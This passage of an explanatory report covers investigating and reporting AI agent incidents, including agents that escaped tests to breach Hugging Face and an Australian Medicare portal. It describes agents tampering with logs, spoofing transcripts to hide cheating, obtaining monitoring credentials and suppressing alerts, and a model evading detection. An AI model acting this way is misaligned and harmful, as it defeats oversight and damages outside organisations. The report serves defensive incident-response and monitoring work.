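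BTW Media rightly warns against dividing six by 141,006 to conclude that about one test run in 23,500 goes wrong. The runs involved different models, tasks and opportunities to reach the internet, and four of the six affected runs hit the same organisation. Including the fourth incident would also change the figure, since it came from outside the original search.

### Reconstructing why a model acted

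In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It later decided that the models' own statements did not justify such strong claims about what they believed.

Its researchers tested the Mythos 5 explanation by showing separate copies of the model each tool result without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's written reasoning during the incident had clearly treated only about 1 per cent that way. The researchers also restarted the session from chosen points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge the possibility but didn't clearly change what it did. It gave up its original route only when it was told unambiguously that the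 target was on the public internet.

These experiments suggest that the model interpreted evidence in favour of continuing its task, but they can't establish what it "believed". A restarted session already contains the model's earlier harmful actions, which may make it more likely to continue, and Anthropic used other models to classify many of the answers. Still, investigators could not have obtained the comparison between 79 per cent and 1 per cent by reading the original transcript. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff.

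### How the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had far fewer runs to review. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 that tested seven models over 122 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. On 28 July, ordinary security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

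AISI then reviewed every run, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, the earliest on 25 July, three days before the alert. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Those fractions aren't reliable failure rates because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI says most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. An investigator who read each transcript separately might have counted several unrelated incidents, or missed how a later agent had obtained an account.

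The network alert revealed one agent's behaviour, but it took the full review to find out how many runs were involved. iTnews reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 past test transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Experts can study 122 runs closely, but a company with ten million customer sessions may be able to read only a random sample. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 sessions and find no problem. If p is the share of all sessions that are bad, the chance of drawing 10,000 good ones is

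(1 − p)^10,000

If responders read a random sample of 10,000 sessions and find no bad ones, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of bad sessions is about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of a clean sample is only 5 per cent. Ten million sessions could therefore still include as many as 3,000 bad ones. For any large clean sample, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of sessions read.

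| Sessions read, with no problem found | Upper bound | Possible bad sessions in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers chose the sessions at random and would recognise every bad one. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles, and there could be up to 6,000 bad sessions overall even if reviewers find none in a sample of 10,000.

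A sample may be enough to measure a common fault, such as an update that spoils one answer in a hundred, but it works badly for rare and serious events. If Anthropic had read a random 10,000 of its 141,006 runs, it would have had a 64 per cent chance of missing all six affected runs. It would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Searching everything gives investigators a chance to find rare cases, but they usually have to rely on software that will miss some. They can partly check for missed cases by reading a random sample of the transcripts the software didn't flag. In Anthropic's largest search, there were about 472 million of these. If staff carefully read 10,000 of them and found nothing, they could conclude only that the software had missed no more than about 140,000 cases. Knowledge of how the scan works, rather than the sample, suggests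 that the true number is probably far lower, because a transcript without any sign of internet access is unlikely to contain an attack on an outside company.

The same arithmetic applies to a timeline written by a language model. If people checked 300 of Hugging Face's 6,280 clusters and found no mistakes, about 60 clusters could still be wrong.

### Missing and altered records

If a company numbers its log entries as it creates them, investigators can detect deletions. For example, if entry 4,001 comes straight after entry 3,950, 50 entries are missing. Investigators need to allow for scheduled deletion before they treat a gap as suspicious. To find events the system never recorded, they need a second source, such as network records.

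Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove existing ones, at least until a set date. It is most useful on a separate system that the agent has no credentials for. An agent that takes over a server may be able to stop it from sending logs, or make it send false ones, but it can't alter the entries already in storage.

OpenAI's models sometimes tried to hide cheating by altering their records, but none of the observed attempts to change the tool-use record affected the logs that OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI also found little evidence that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers.

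This reflects well on how OpenAI kept those logs, but it covers only the attempts OpenAI observed. A successful deletion would be harder to notice. The models also wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were trying to do, which probably made the attempts easier to find. If a model didn't write down its plans, investigators might have only the altered record.

Wijk and colleagues likewise found that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of a longer effort to make the test's scorer accept their cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were "spoofed". This may be compatible with OpenAI's finding, because an agent can write a false account of its work into a transcript, which could fool anyone who reads only the transcript, while a separate log correctly records every command the agent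 ran, including the one that produced the false account.

Records outside the developer's control are easier for an agent to change. In AISI's case, after someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Later visitors to the project's page might have seen only the edited version, but AISI could identify the agent's edits from its transcripts. Hugging Face could rely less on the logs it recovered from the outside base, because the agents had controlled that machine and could have changed them. It therefore needed its own server logs to confirm what the agents had done.

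## Who must be told, when, and with what evidence

Reconstructing an incident can take weeks. The people affected usually need to act sooner, and some laws give a company only two or three days to tell the authorities. Companies therefore have to send their first notices before the investigation is finished and correct them later.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments, often before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it, which can involve outsiders.

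One event can call for response, reporting and sharing. OpenAI's contact with Hugging Face on 20 July was part of the response, because each company had records the other needed. A filing with a regulator about the same break-in would be reporting, and a warning to rival developers about how the agents got out would be sharing.

The Forum warns against rules that would make developers report a near miss just because they had told others about it, since developers would then share less. It also warns that requiring reports doesn't give the recipient the capacity to act on them. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file reports, so its preference for narrow definitions is unsurprising. However, an Australian agency's handling of an email from OpenAI in September 2026 supports the second warning.

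In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. By May 2026 they had piloted this only among themselves. The arrangement may help another developer prevent a similar incident, but it does not directly help a hospital or government agency that an AI agent has already broken into.

### Channels that predate AI

A company can usually reach its customers through a status page, an email or a named contact, and customer contracts may set a deadline for telling them. Outsiders are harder to reach because the company may not know who they are. When an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise attacked an open-source project, the institute told GitHub, the site where the agent had posted its code, before publishing its report. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, GitHub suspended the agent's account,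 helped remove what the agent had left behind and notified affected users.

If an incident exposes personal data, the EU's GDPR generally requires the company to tell the privacy regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. If the risk to the people concerned is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires the essential services and digital companies it covers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later.

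Software vendors need to hear about flaws in their products. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws the company finds in commercial and open-source software, including those its AI finds. The company reports them privately and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. This process suits flaws that nobody has exploited. If an agent has already used a flaw to enter someone's system, the system's owner needs a separate notice about the break-in.

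### What the AI laws add

Laws written for AI add duties to report the most serious events. The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of those models can sign a voluntary code of practice with more precise deadlines.

| Rule | Events that trigger a report | Recipient | Deadline for the first report | Applies from |
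|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | National market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect, probably, until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
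| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
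| New York, RAISE Act | Closely modelled on California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

In December 2026 the New York duty had therefore not yet begun.

The code sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches and a 15-day limit for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The limit is two days for critical infrastructure and ten days for deaths.

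California requires the report to include only the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, the EU code requires much more: the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions, and a root cause analysis. Signatories then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documents for at least five years.

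The Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because such deadlines produce unreliable reports. The EU's rules largely meet this objection. The code's updates give a developer time to work out the cause, Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and the GDPR lets a company supply information in phases. Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in ways that could hide the cause.

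A larger weakness is that many incidents fall outside these laws. California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
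- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents' behaviour met the last condition, which lawyers could argue either way. The roughly 18,000 posts that OpenAI's agents wrote to a dormant German-language wiki are even harder to classify. OpenAI treated them as misalignment, not as a security incident, and The Next Web points out that the case doesn't clearly fit the EU code's categories either.

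### Which record supplies each fact

In the earlier insurance example, the customer who received the wrong medical report complained at 09:30 on 4 March. If the GDPR applied and the insurer counted from the complaint, it would have until 09:30 on 7 March to tell the regulator.

| Required fact | Record that can supply it | What the insurer could state on 4 March | What it should leave provisional |
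|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | Tool-call trace and cloud audit log, with clocks aligned | The agent sent the report at about 10:14 on 3 March | Whether earlier emails also went to the wrong people |
| Affected people | Record of file ownership, matched with recipients | One customer's report reached another customer | The total, since a later search finds eleven more cases |
| Model version | Model request log and deployment record | Version 14 of the agent handled the request | Whether other versions have the same fault |
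| Cause | Comparison of versions, change records, repeated tests | The insurer is still looking for it | Any link to the update until staff have checked for badly labelled files |
| Corrective action | Feature-flag, deployment and identity logs | Staff switched off the agent's email tool, and when | Whether the fix holds and whether the recipient deleted the file |

The start time is the easiest entry to get wrong. "The incident began on 3 March" is false if the team later finds a case from 1 March, so it is safer to write "the earliest case we have found so far was on 3 March."

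A notice that reports no evidence of wider harm should state which systems staff searched and which dates the search covered. It should also describe what the model did without asserting what it believed. The AI Security Institute, for example, could not establish when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Mondaq suggests that companies practise by choosing one important agent task and trying to answer such questions from records alone, including which records would still exist 90 days later. A company can do this in an afternoon and find, for example, that it doesn't log which version of the agent sent an email.

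### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website where the agency publishes Medicare statistics. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files.

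Accounts date the access to either 18 or 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a chronology based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts it between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California and in UTC.

OpenAI found the access to the Medicare web portal in records of its own agents. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company began reviewing past activity for misalignment after the Hugging Face incident. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. Services Australia had not raised an alarm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

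| Period, in eastern Australian time | Length | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI found the access only by searching old runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone |
| 02:42 on 10 September to 14:12 on 11 September | 35½ hours | The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day |
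| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | A weekend passed, then staff tested whether the weakness was real |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Officials rated the impact low and briefed ministers' offices in stages |

Only monitoring could have shortened the first delay. A reporting deadline would not have helped, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was reasonable, since telling a government about a break-in that never happened would be serious. But the email OpenAI eventually sent contained fairly few conclusions. In it, OpenAI said that a model had made the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found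 no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It could probably have sent most of that in August, though it hasn't disclosed what it knew when.

OpenAI's choice of inbox made the third delay likely. It wrote about a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, described the inbox as prone to hoaxes and admitted that the agency could manage it better. A daily check should have found the email on 10 September, so staff either missed it that day or didn't look. If OpenAI had called the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, someone who could act would probably have known much sooner.

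Services Australia took the site offline at 6 pm on 15 September, more than five and a half days after the email arrived. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until 19 September, the same day an official in Gallagher's office asked whether anyone had involved it. Services Australia's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on verifying the problem, reducing the danger and searching for further activity. Those priorities were sensible, but the institute could have started asking OpenAI about the model at the same time.

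At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

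Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The known facts were still changing. In September the government named three other websites that the agents might have visited and described those visits as normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that the agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, including some non-public data.

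### Early notice and its risks

The best reason to send an incomplete notice is that the recipient can do things the sender can't. Only Services Australia could close its website. The weakness remained open for more than a month after OpenAI documented it, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it.

The recipient's records also expire. If Services Australia deleted its web logs after 60 days, then on 12 August it would still have had the entries from 19 June. By 10 September its oldest entry would have dated from 12 July, and the agency would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agent did. Nobody has published the agency's real retention period, but its staff spent days checking their own logs against the email.

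The event probably fell outside all of the AI rules, since it injured nobody, caused little damage as far as is known, and involved an unreleased model on the other side of the world. If the rules had applied and their reporting periods had started on 12 August, notice would have been due by 15 August in New York, by 17 August under the EU code's limit for cybersecurity breaches, and by 27 August in California. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the inquiry that his company would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

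Early notices will contain mistakes. In July, OpenAI told the public it had deactivated its research model, then found a related copy running the next day. A company that sends a hundred hurried warnings will send some about break-ins that didn't happen, and recipients may stop reading them carefully. The sender can limit the damage by marking each statement as confirmed or provisional, giving the time of the next update, and correcting errors in writing. These steps don't help much if the first notice contains a confident reassurance that turns out to be wrong. The sender should therefore hold reassurances to a higher standard than warnings, because a customer who wrongly believes a password is safe may lose an account, while changing a password unnecessarily takes only a few minutes.

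Lawyers have a different reason to wait, because whatever a company discloses may be used against it in a lawsuit. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that OpenAI should not have made that disclosure.

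Withholding information from investigators can also create legal risk. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and points to its published technical reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Australia plans to change these incentives. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November the government accepted every recommendation of its review, including mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, with a bill due in 2027. Companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, although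 the government has not settled the reporting deadline. The protection would need to cover honest mistakes in early reports, or companies would still have a reason to wait until they were certain.

The risk of revealing exploitable details is mainly a reason to delay publication. A private notice can give the affected organisation a person to call, along with the time of access and the network addresses, so its staff can find the activity in their own logs. The sender can share the exact steps through a secure channel once it has confirmed the recipient's identity. Publication can follow once the weakness is fixed.

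OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September, governs publication. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and the Hugging Face incident would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Tom's Hardware adds that cases affecting a third party are treated the same way, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". This may be why the six reports released that day didn't mention Medicare.

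A slower schedule for publication is defensible while someone else's system is exposed, but with no time limit, the public has no date by which to expect an account and the affected organisation comes under pressure. On 18 September an official in Gallagher's office who had read about the framework asked whether OpenAI was about to publish the Medicare case. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree to release nothing without mutual consent. By then the website had been offline for nearly three days, so publication could no longer endanger it, though other government sites might have had the same weakness.

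## What is gained and lost by reusing existing systems under pressure

When Services Australia received OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, staff checked it against the agency's own logs because they had little else to use. Most responders are in that position on the first day of an AI incident. They can decide how far to trust their existing systems, but a better system could only have recorded the incident if it was set up beforehand.

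| | Existing systems | Bespoke AI tooling |
|---|---|---|
| Availability on day one | Already running on most machines | Only where someone connected it beforehand |
| Staff familiarity | On-call engineers use them every week | Often only the team that built it knows it well |
| Coverage | Logins, networks, servers and outages, whatever caused them | Conversations, reasoning and tool calls, on connected workloads |
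| Understanding of model behaviour | Almost none | Can compare an agent's actions with its instructions, with some errors |
| Capacity | Sized for normal traffic | Limited by the computing power needed to read long sessions |
| Cost | Mostly paid for already | Development, plus computing for every session |
| Privacy | Often works without the text of conversations | Usually needs the text |
| Independence | Often shares accounts and servers with the system under investigation | May share those too, and may use the same model |

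The factor in the first row can cancel out the others. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the hacking tests in July 2026, so their ability to interpret model behaviour did not help.

### Capacity and cost

Reading AI sessions takes far more computing power than checking server logs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" from monitoring every customer session in which its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September, uses tools.

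The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much computing capacity it can take to investigate a single incident. OpenAI first allowed Wijk and colleagues to process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged 5 million tokens, reading them all once would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the second. Investigators need many such passes, because each answer raises new questions. The team estimates that in six days it used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few companies could find that much capacity at short notice without an existing agreement.

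The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which even a basic server log records. They gave only approximate start and end times for each session, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing power. The investigators estimated these times, then checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. A purpose-built record can contain detailed reasoning and still be worse than a web server's log for establishing which events happened first.

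### What ordinary alerts can and can't detect

The best argument for reuse is that conventional tools raised OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. They were running before anyone had thought of this kind of incident, and responders knew how to use them.

However, those alerts make ordinary security tools look more effective than they are. Each alert responded to something that a human intruder or a faulty program might also do, and OpenAI's timeline shows none during the attack on Hugging Face itself. The tools work well when an agent acts like an intruder, but much less well when its activity resembles a busy user's.

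Existing incident procedures carry over to AI systems better than existing detectors do. Microsoft handles AI incidents in three stages. In the first hour, staff block known bad inputs or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases, perhaps thousands of them, and widen the restrictions. They change the classifier or the model only after that. Most companies can carry out the first stage with controls they already have. The second stage needs software that can search model outputs in bulk, and the third needs people who understand the model, so a company that relies entirely on its existing systems is unlikely to get past the first stage.

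Meghnagi and colleagues make the opposing case in an August 2026 article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that issues security guidance. They argue that logging one event at a time is not enough for agents, because a compromised session may run through several agents, document searches and tool calls before its purpose becomes visible. General security tools typically store each event as a row with a user, a machine, an action and a result, which leaves no natural place for the instruction an agent was following or the web page that redirected it.

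No security tool would have interpreted the agents' messages, but a simple count of new folders, compared with the number of packages researchers needed, could have revealed that something was badly wrong. The part of OpenAI's package store that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Roughly 1.2 million were the agents' messages and pieces of files. From a first look at the rest, Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5 per cent came from legitimate use. If so, the total was about 20 times what normal work would have produced.

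Hugging Face's experience also suggests that awkward formats slow responders down more than they stop them. Its staff could still reconstruct the attack with the help of ordinary server records, though this does little for customers whose data has already been taken.

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that companies extend their existing incident response rather than start again, in particular by adding identifiers that link single events into traces. The four are consultants at Deloitte, which has an interest in companies seeking help with this, but the advice is modest. Passing one identifier from the agent to the file store and the email system costs little compared with a new monitoring product, and it removes much of the objection about formats.

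### When agents obtain the monitoring system's credentials

Reusing existing systems is most dangerous when an incident reaches the systems responders are using to investigate it. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents had read 956 secrets from a single cloud service by 14:43 UTC on 19 July, two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert. The secrets included master keys for the package store and sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, apparently the same tool that had raised the alert.

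OpenAI doesn't say what those credentials allowed, and it reports no sign that agents used them against the sensors. A credential that only lets a sensor deliver its records might let someone else deliver false ones, and an administrator's credential might let its holder switch sensors off.

The same overlap weakened some of the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board a day after agents had gained administrator access to the servers running the package store. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board but can't rule it out. A copy made automatically on 13 July and kept elsewhere would have settled whether anyone did.

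OpenAI's report recommends several overlapping and independent controls for every security goal, on the assumption that models may attack the controls as well as the systems they protect. A hypothetical example shows why independence matters. Suppose a log store and an alerting service each fail in 5 per cent of serious incidents. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.25 per cent. If one credential can also disable both, and intruders obtain it in 2 per cent of incidents, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.2 per cent, nine times as high. Adding a third detector under the same credential would reduce the chance of losing them all only to about 2 per cent, whereas moving one of the original two to a separate account would remove most of the risk.

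Logs and alerts therefore need separate access and separate storage, both from the AI system and from each other:

- An append-only log store sits in a different account from the AI system's servers.
- The credentials of the security tools stay in a different secrets service from the one that research or production software uses.
- Each sensor sends a regular signal, and a system outside the monitored network raises an alert when the signal stops.
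- Alerts reach the on-call engineer by a route that still works if the log store is full or offline.

Combining logging and alerting in one service creates a risk even without an intruder. If a flood of entries blocks the service, the company loses its evidence and its warning at the same time.

Software that reads the evidence should be independent too. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of their analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose session they were reading. Sabin (2026), in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, reports that Ajeya Cotra and her colleagues don't believe the model deceived them but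 have no way to confirm it. Using another company's model for part of the work would at least have made a shared bias easier to spot, but it would also have meant sending that company the raw reasoning that OpenAI guards most closely.

### The outage of December 2024

Monitoring and response can fail together without an attacker. On 11 December 2024, a new telemetry service caused ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video service Sora to degrade badly or go down for much of an afternoon. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, OpenAI's post-mortem, describes how the service, which was meant to improve reliability, locked engineers out of the systems they needed for the repair.

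OpenAI runs its services on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across large groups of servers called clusters. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, which does the work, such as running the model. The new service collected detailed measurements from the control plane. Its configuration made every server in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request used more resources the larger the cluster was.

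If the load from each request is proportional to the number of servers, n, and every server sends one, the total load grows with n². In an invented example, a live cluster of 2,000 servers is 20 times as large as a test cluster of 100 but has to handle 400 times the load. This difference shows why OpenAI's trial on a test cluster the day before found nothing wrong. Engineers had also checked how much processing power and memory the new service used, but not how many requests it would send to the control plane.

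A second mechanism hid the fault while it spread. Programs in a cluster find one another through DNS, an address book that relied on the control plane. Each server kept a temporary copy of the addresses, so services kept working for up to 20 minutes after the control plane failed, and the rollout continued during that time.

Detection worked very well. Alerts fired at 3:13 pm Pacific time, and by 3:16 pm, when customers first noticed problems, engineers had identified the cause. The remedy was to remove the new service, but engineers could do that only through the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept their commands. They tried at the same time to shrink the clusters, block the network route used by the resource-intensive requests, and give the control plane more servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm, more than four hours after engineers had identified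 the cause.

The OpenAI case shows risks in both new and existing systems. A company that rushes out new monitoring during an AI incident could bring down the service it is trying to watch, which is a good reason to prefer tools that have already worked in normal use. But OpenAI's established tools for reversing a bad change also failed, because they depended on what had broken. People who are used to a system can overlook how much else must work for it to run.

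In December 2024, a telemetry change went wrong after reaching every cluster within half an hour. OpenAI then planned emergency access to the control plane that would work under any load, slower rollouts with cluster health checks, and tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults. Its response to the July 2026 incident calls for the same caution because it involves placing more sensors on machines and connecting monitors to many more workloads, though OpenAI has strong reasons to make these changes quickly.

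### Would reasoning monitors have caught the July attack?

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has now deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. This is its strongest claim for custom tools, but it is the company's own judgement, made after the breach.

Even if the claim is true, the page could have come too late to prevent some of the earlier activity. The first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so "more than a day" before it means any time before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents had first reached the internet through the rebuilt package store more than two days before that cutoff. They had also been running code in a Modal customer's program since 08:30 on 9 July, so a page sent just before the cutoff would have come about 20 hours too late to protect that customer. A page prompted by the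 first message on the new board, at 16:01 on 8 July, would have protected the customer and given staff about 60 hours before the leak. OpenAI doesn't specify which activity would have triggered the page, calling it only the "initial relevant activity".

There is good evidence that the agents left signs a monitor could have detected. They wrote openly about wanting to cheat, and Wijk and colleagues found that many recognised the attack as outside their task. OpenAI replayed some of the sessions through auto-review, a product feature in which a second model examines risky tool calls before they run. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. Auto-review is a different tool from the monitor in the claim, but the result makes the claim more believable.

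The main weakness is hindsight. OpenAI acknowledges that it used lessons from the incident to improve its searches of old sessions. If those lessons also shaped the deployed monitor, the July attack is the one it is most likely to detect. Monitors of this type also miss cases. When Wijk and colleagues used a model to search their transcripts for falsified tool results, it found 96 affected transcripts but overlooked several cases they knew about from other evidence.

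False alarms also take up staff time. If the monitor wrongly paged staff for one run in every 1,000, a batch of 30,000 agents would produce 30 false pages. At half an hour each, one responder would need 15 hours to clear them.

No outsider has checked the claim, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover it. They came closest when they remarked that the company's ordinary cybersecurity filters, which it had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes of an incident.

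OpenAI could run a fair test by giving an outside team a fixed version of the monitor and all the sessions from a period that includes 8 to 11 July, including sessions of ordinary research work. The team would report when the first relevant page occurred and how many other pages came before it. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that the monitor would have flagged the agents at some point, but much less clear that staff would have acted in time.

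### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The counterfactual applies to July's models, and later models may reveal less. Cotra told Sabin that relying only on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. A monitor tuned to July's agents has a similar problem.

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, it said the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its written reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the more detailed model card, as quoted by The Stack.

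OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, flag counts are hard to interpret when monitorability is falling. If a monitor caught 80 per cent of one model's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of the next one's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so better behaviour probably explains at least part of the drop.

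Some outside experts are more worried about where this leads. Fortune (2026) reports concern over Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same internal layers several times. The experts feared that other developers would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think looping made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

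OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. Ordinary logs already contain some of the evidence for such audits. A firewall logs a connection whatever the agent wrote about it, and a file store logs a download even if the agent never mentioned the file. As written reasoning becomes less informative, these systems will matter more, provided that agents can't change the logs.

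### Preparing existing systems for an AI incident

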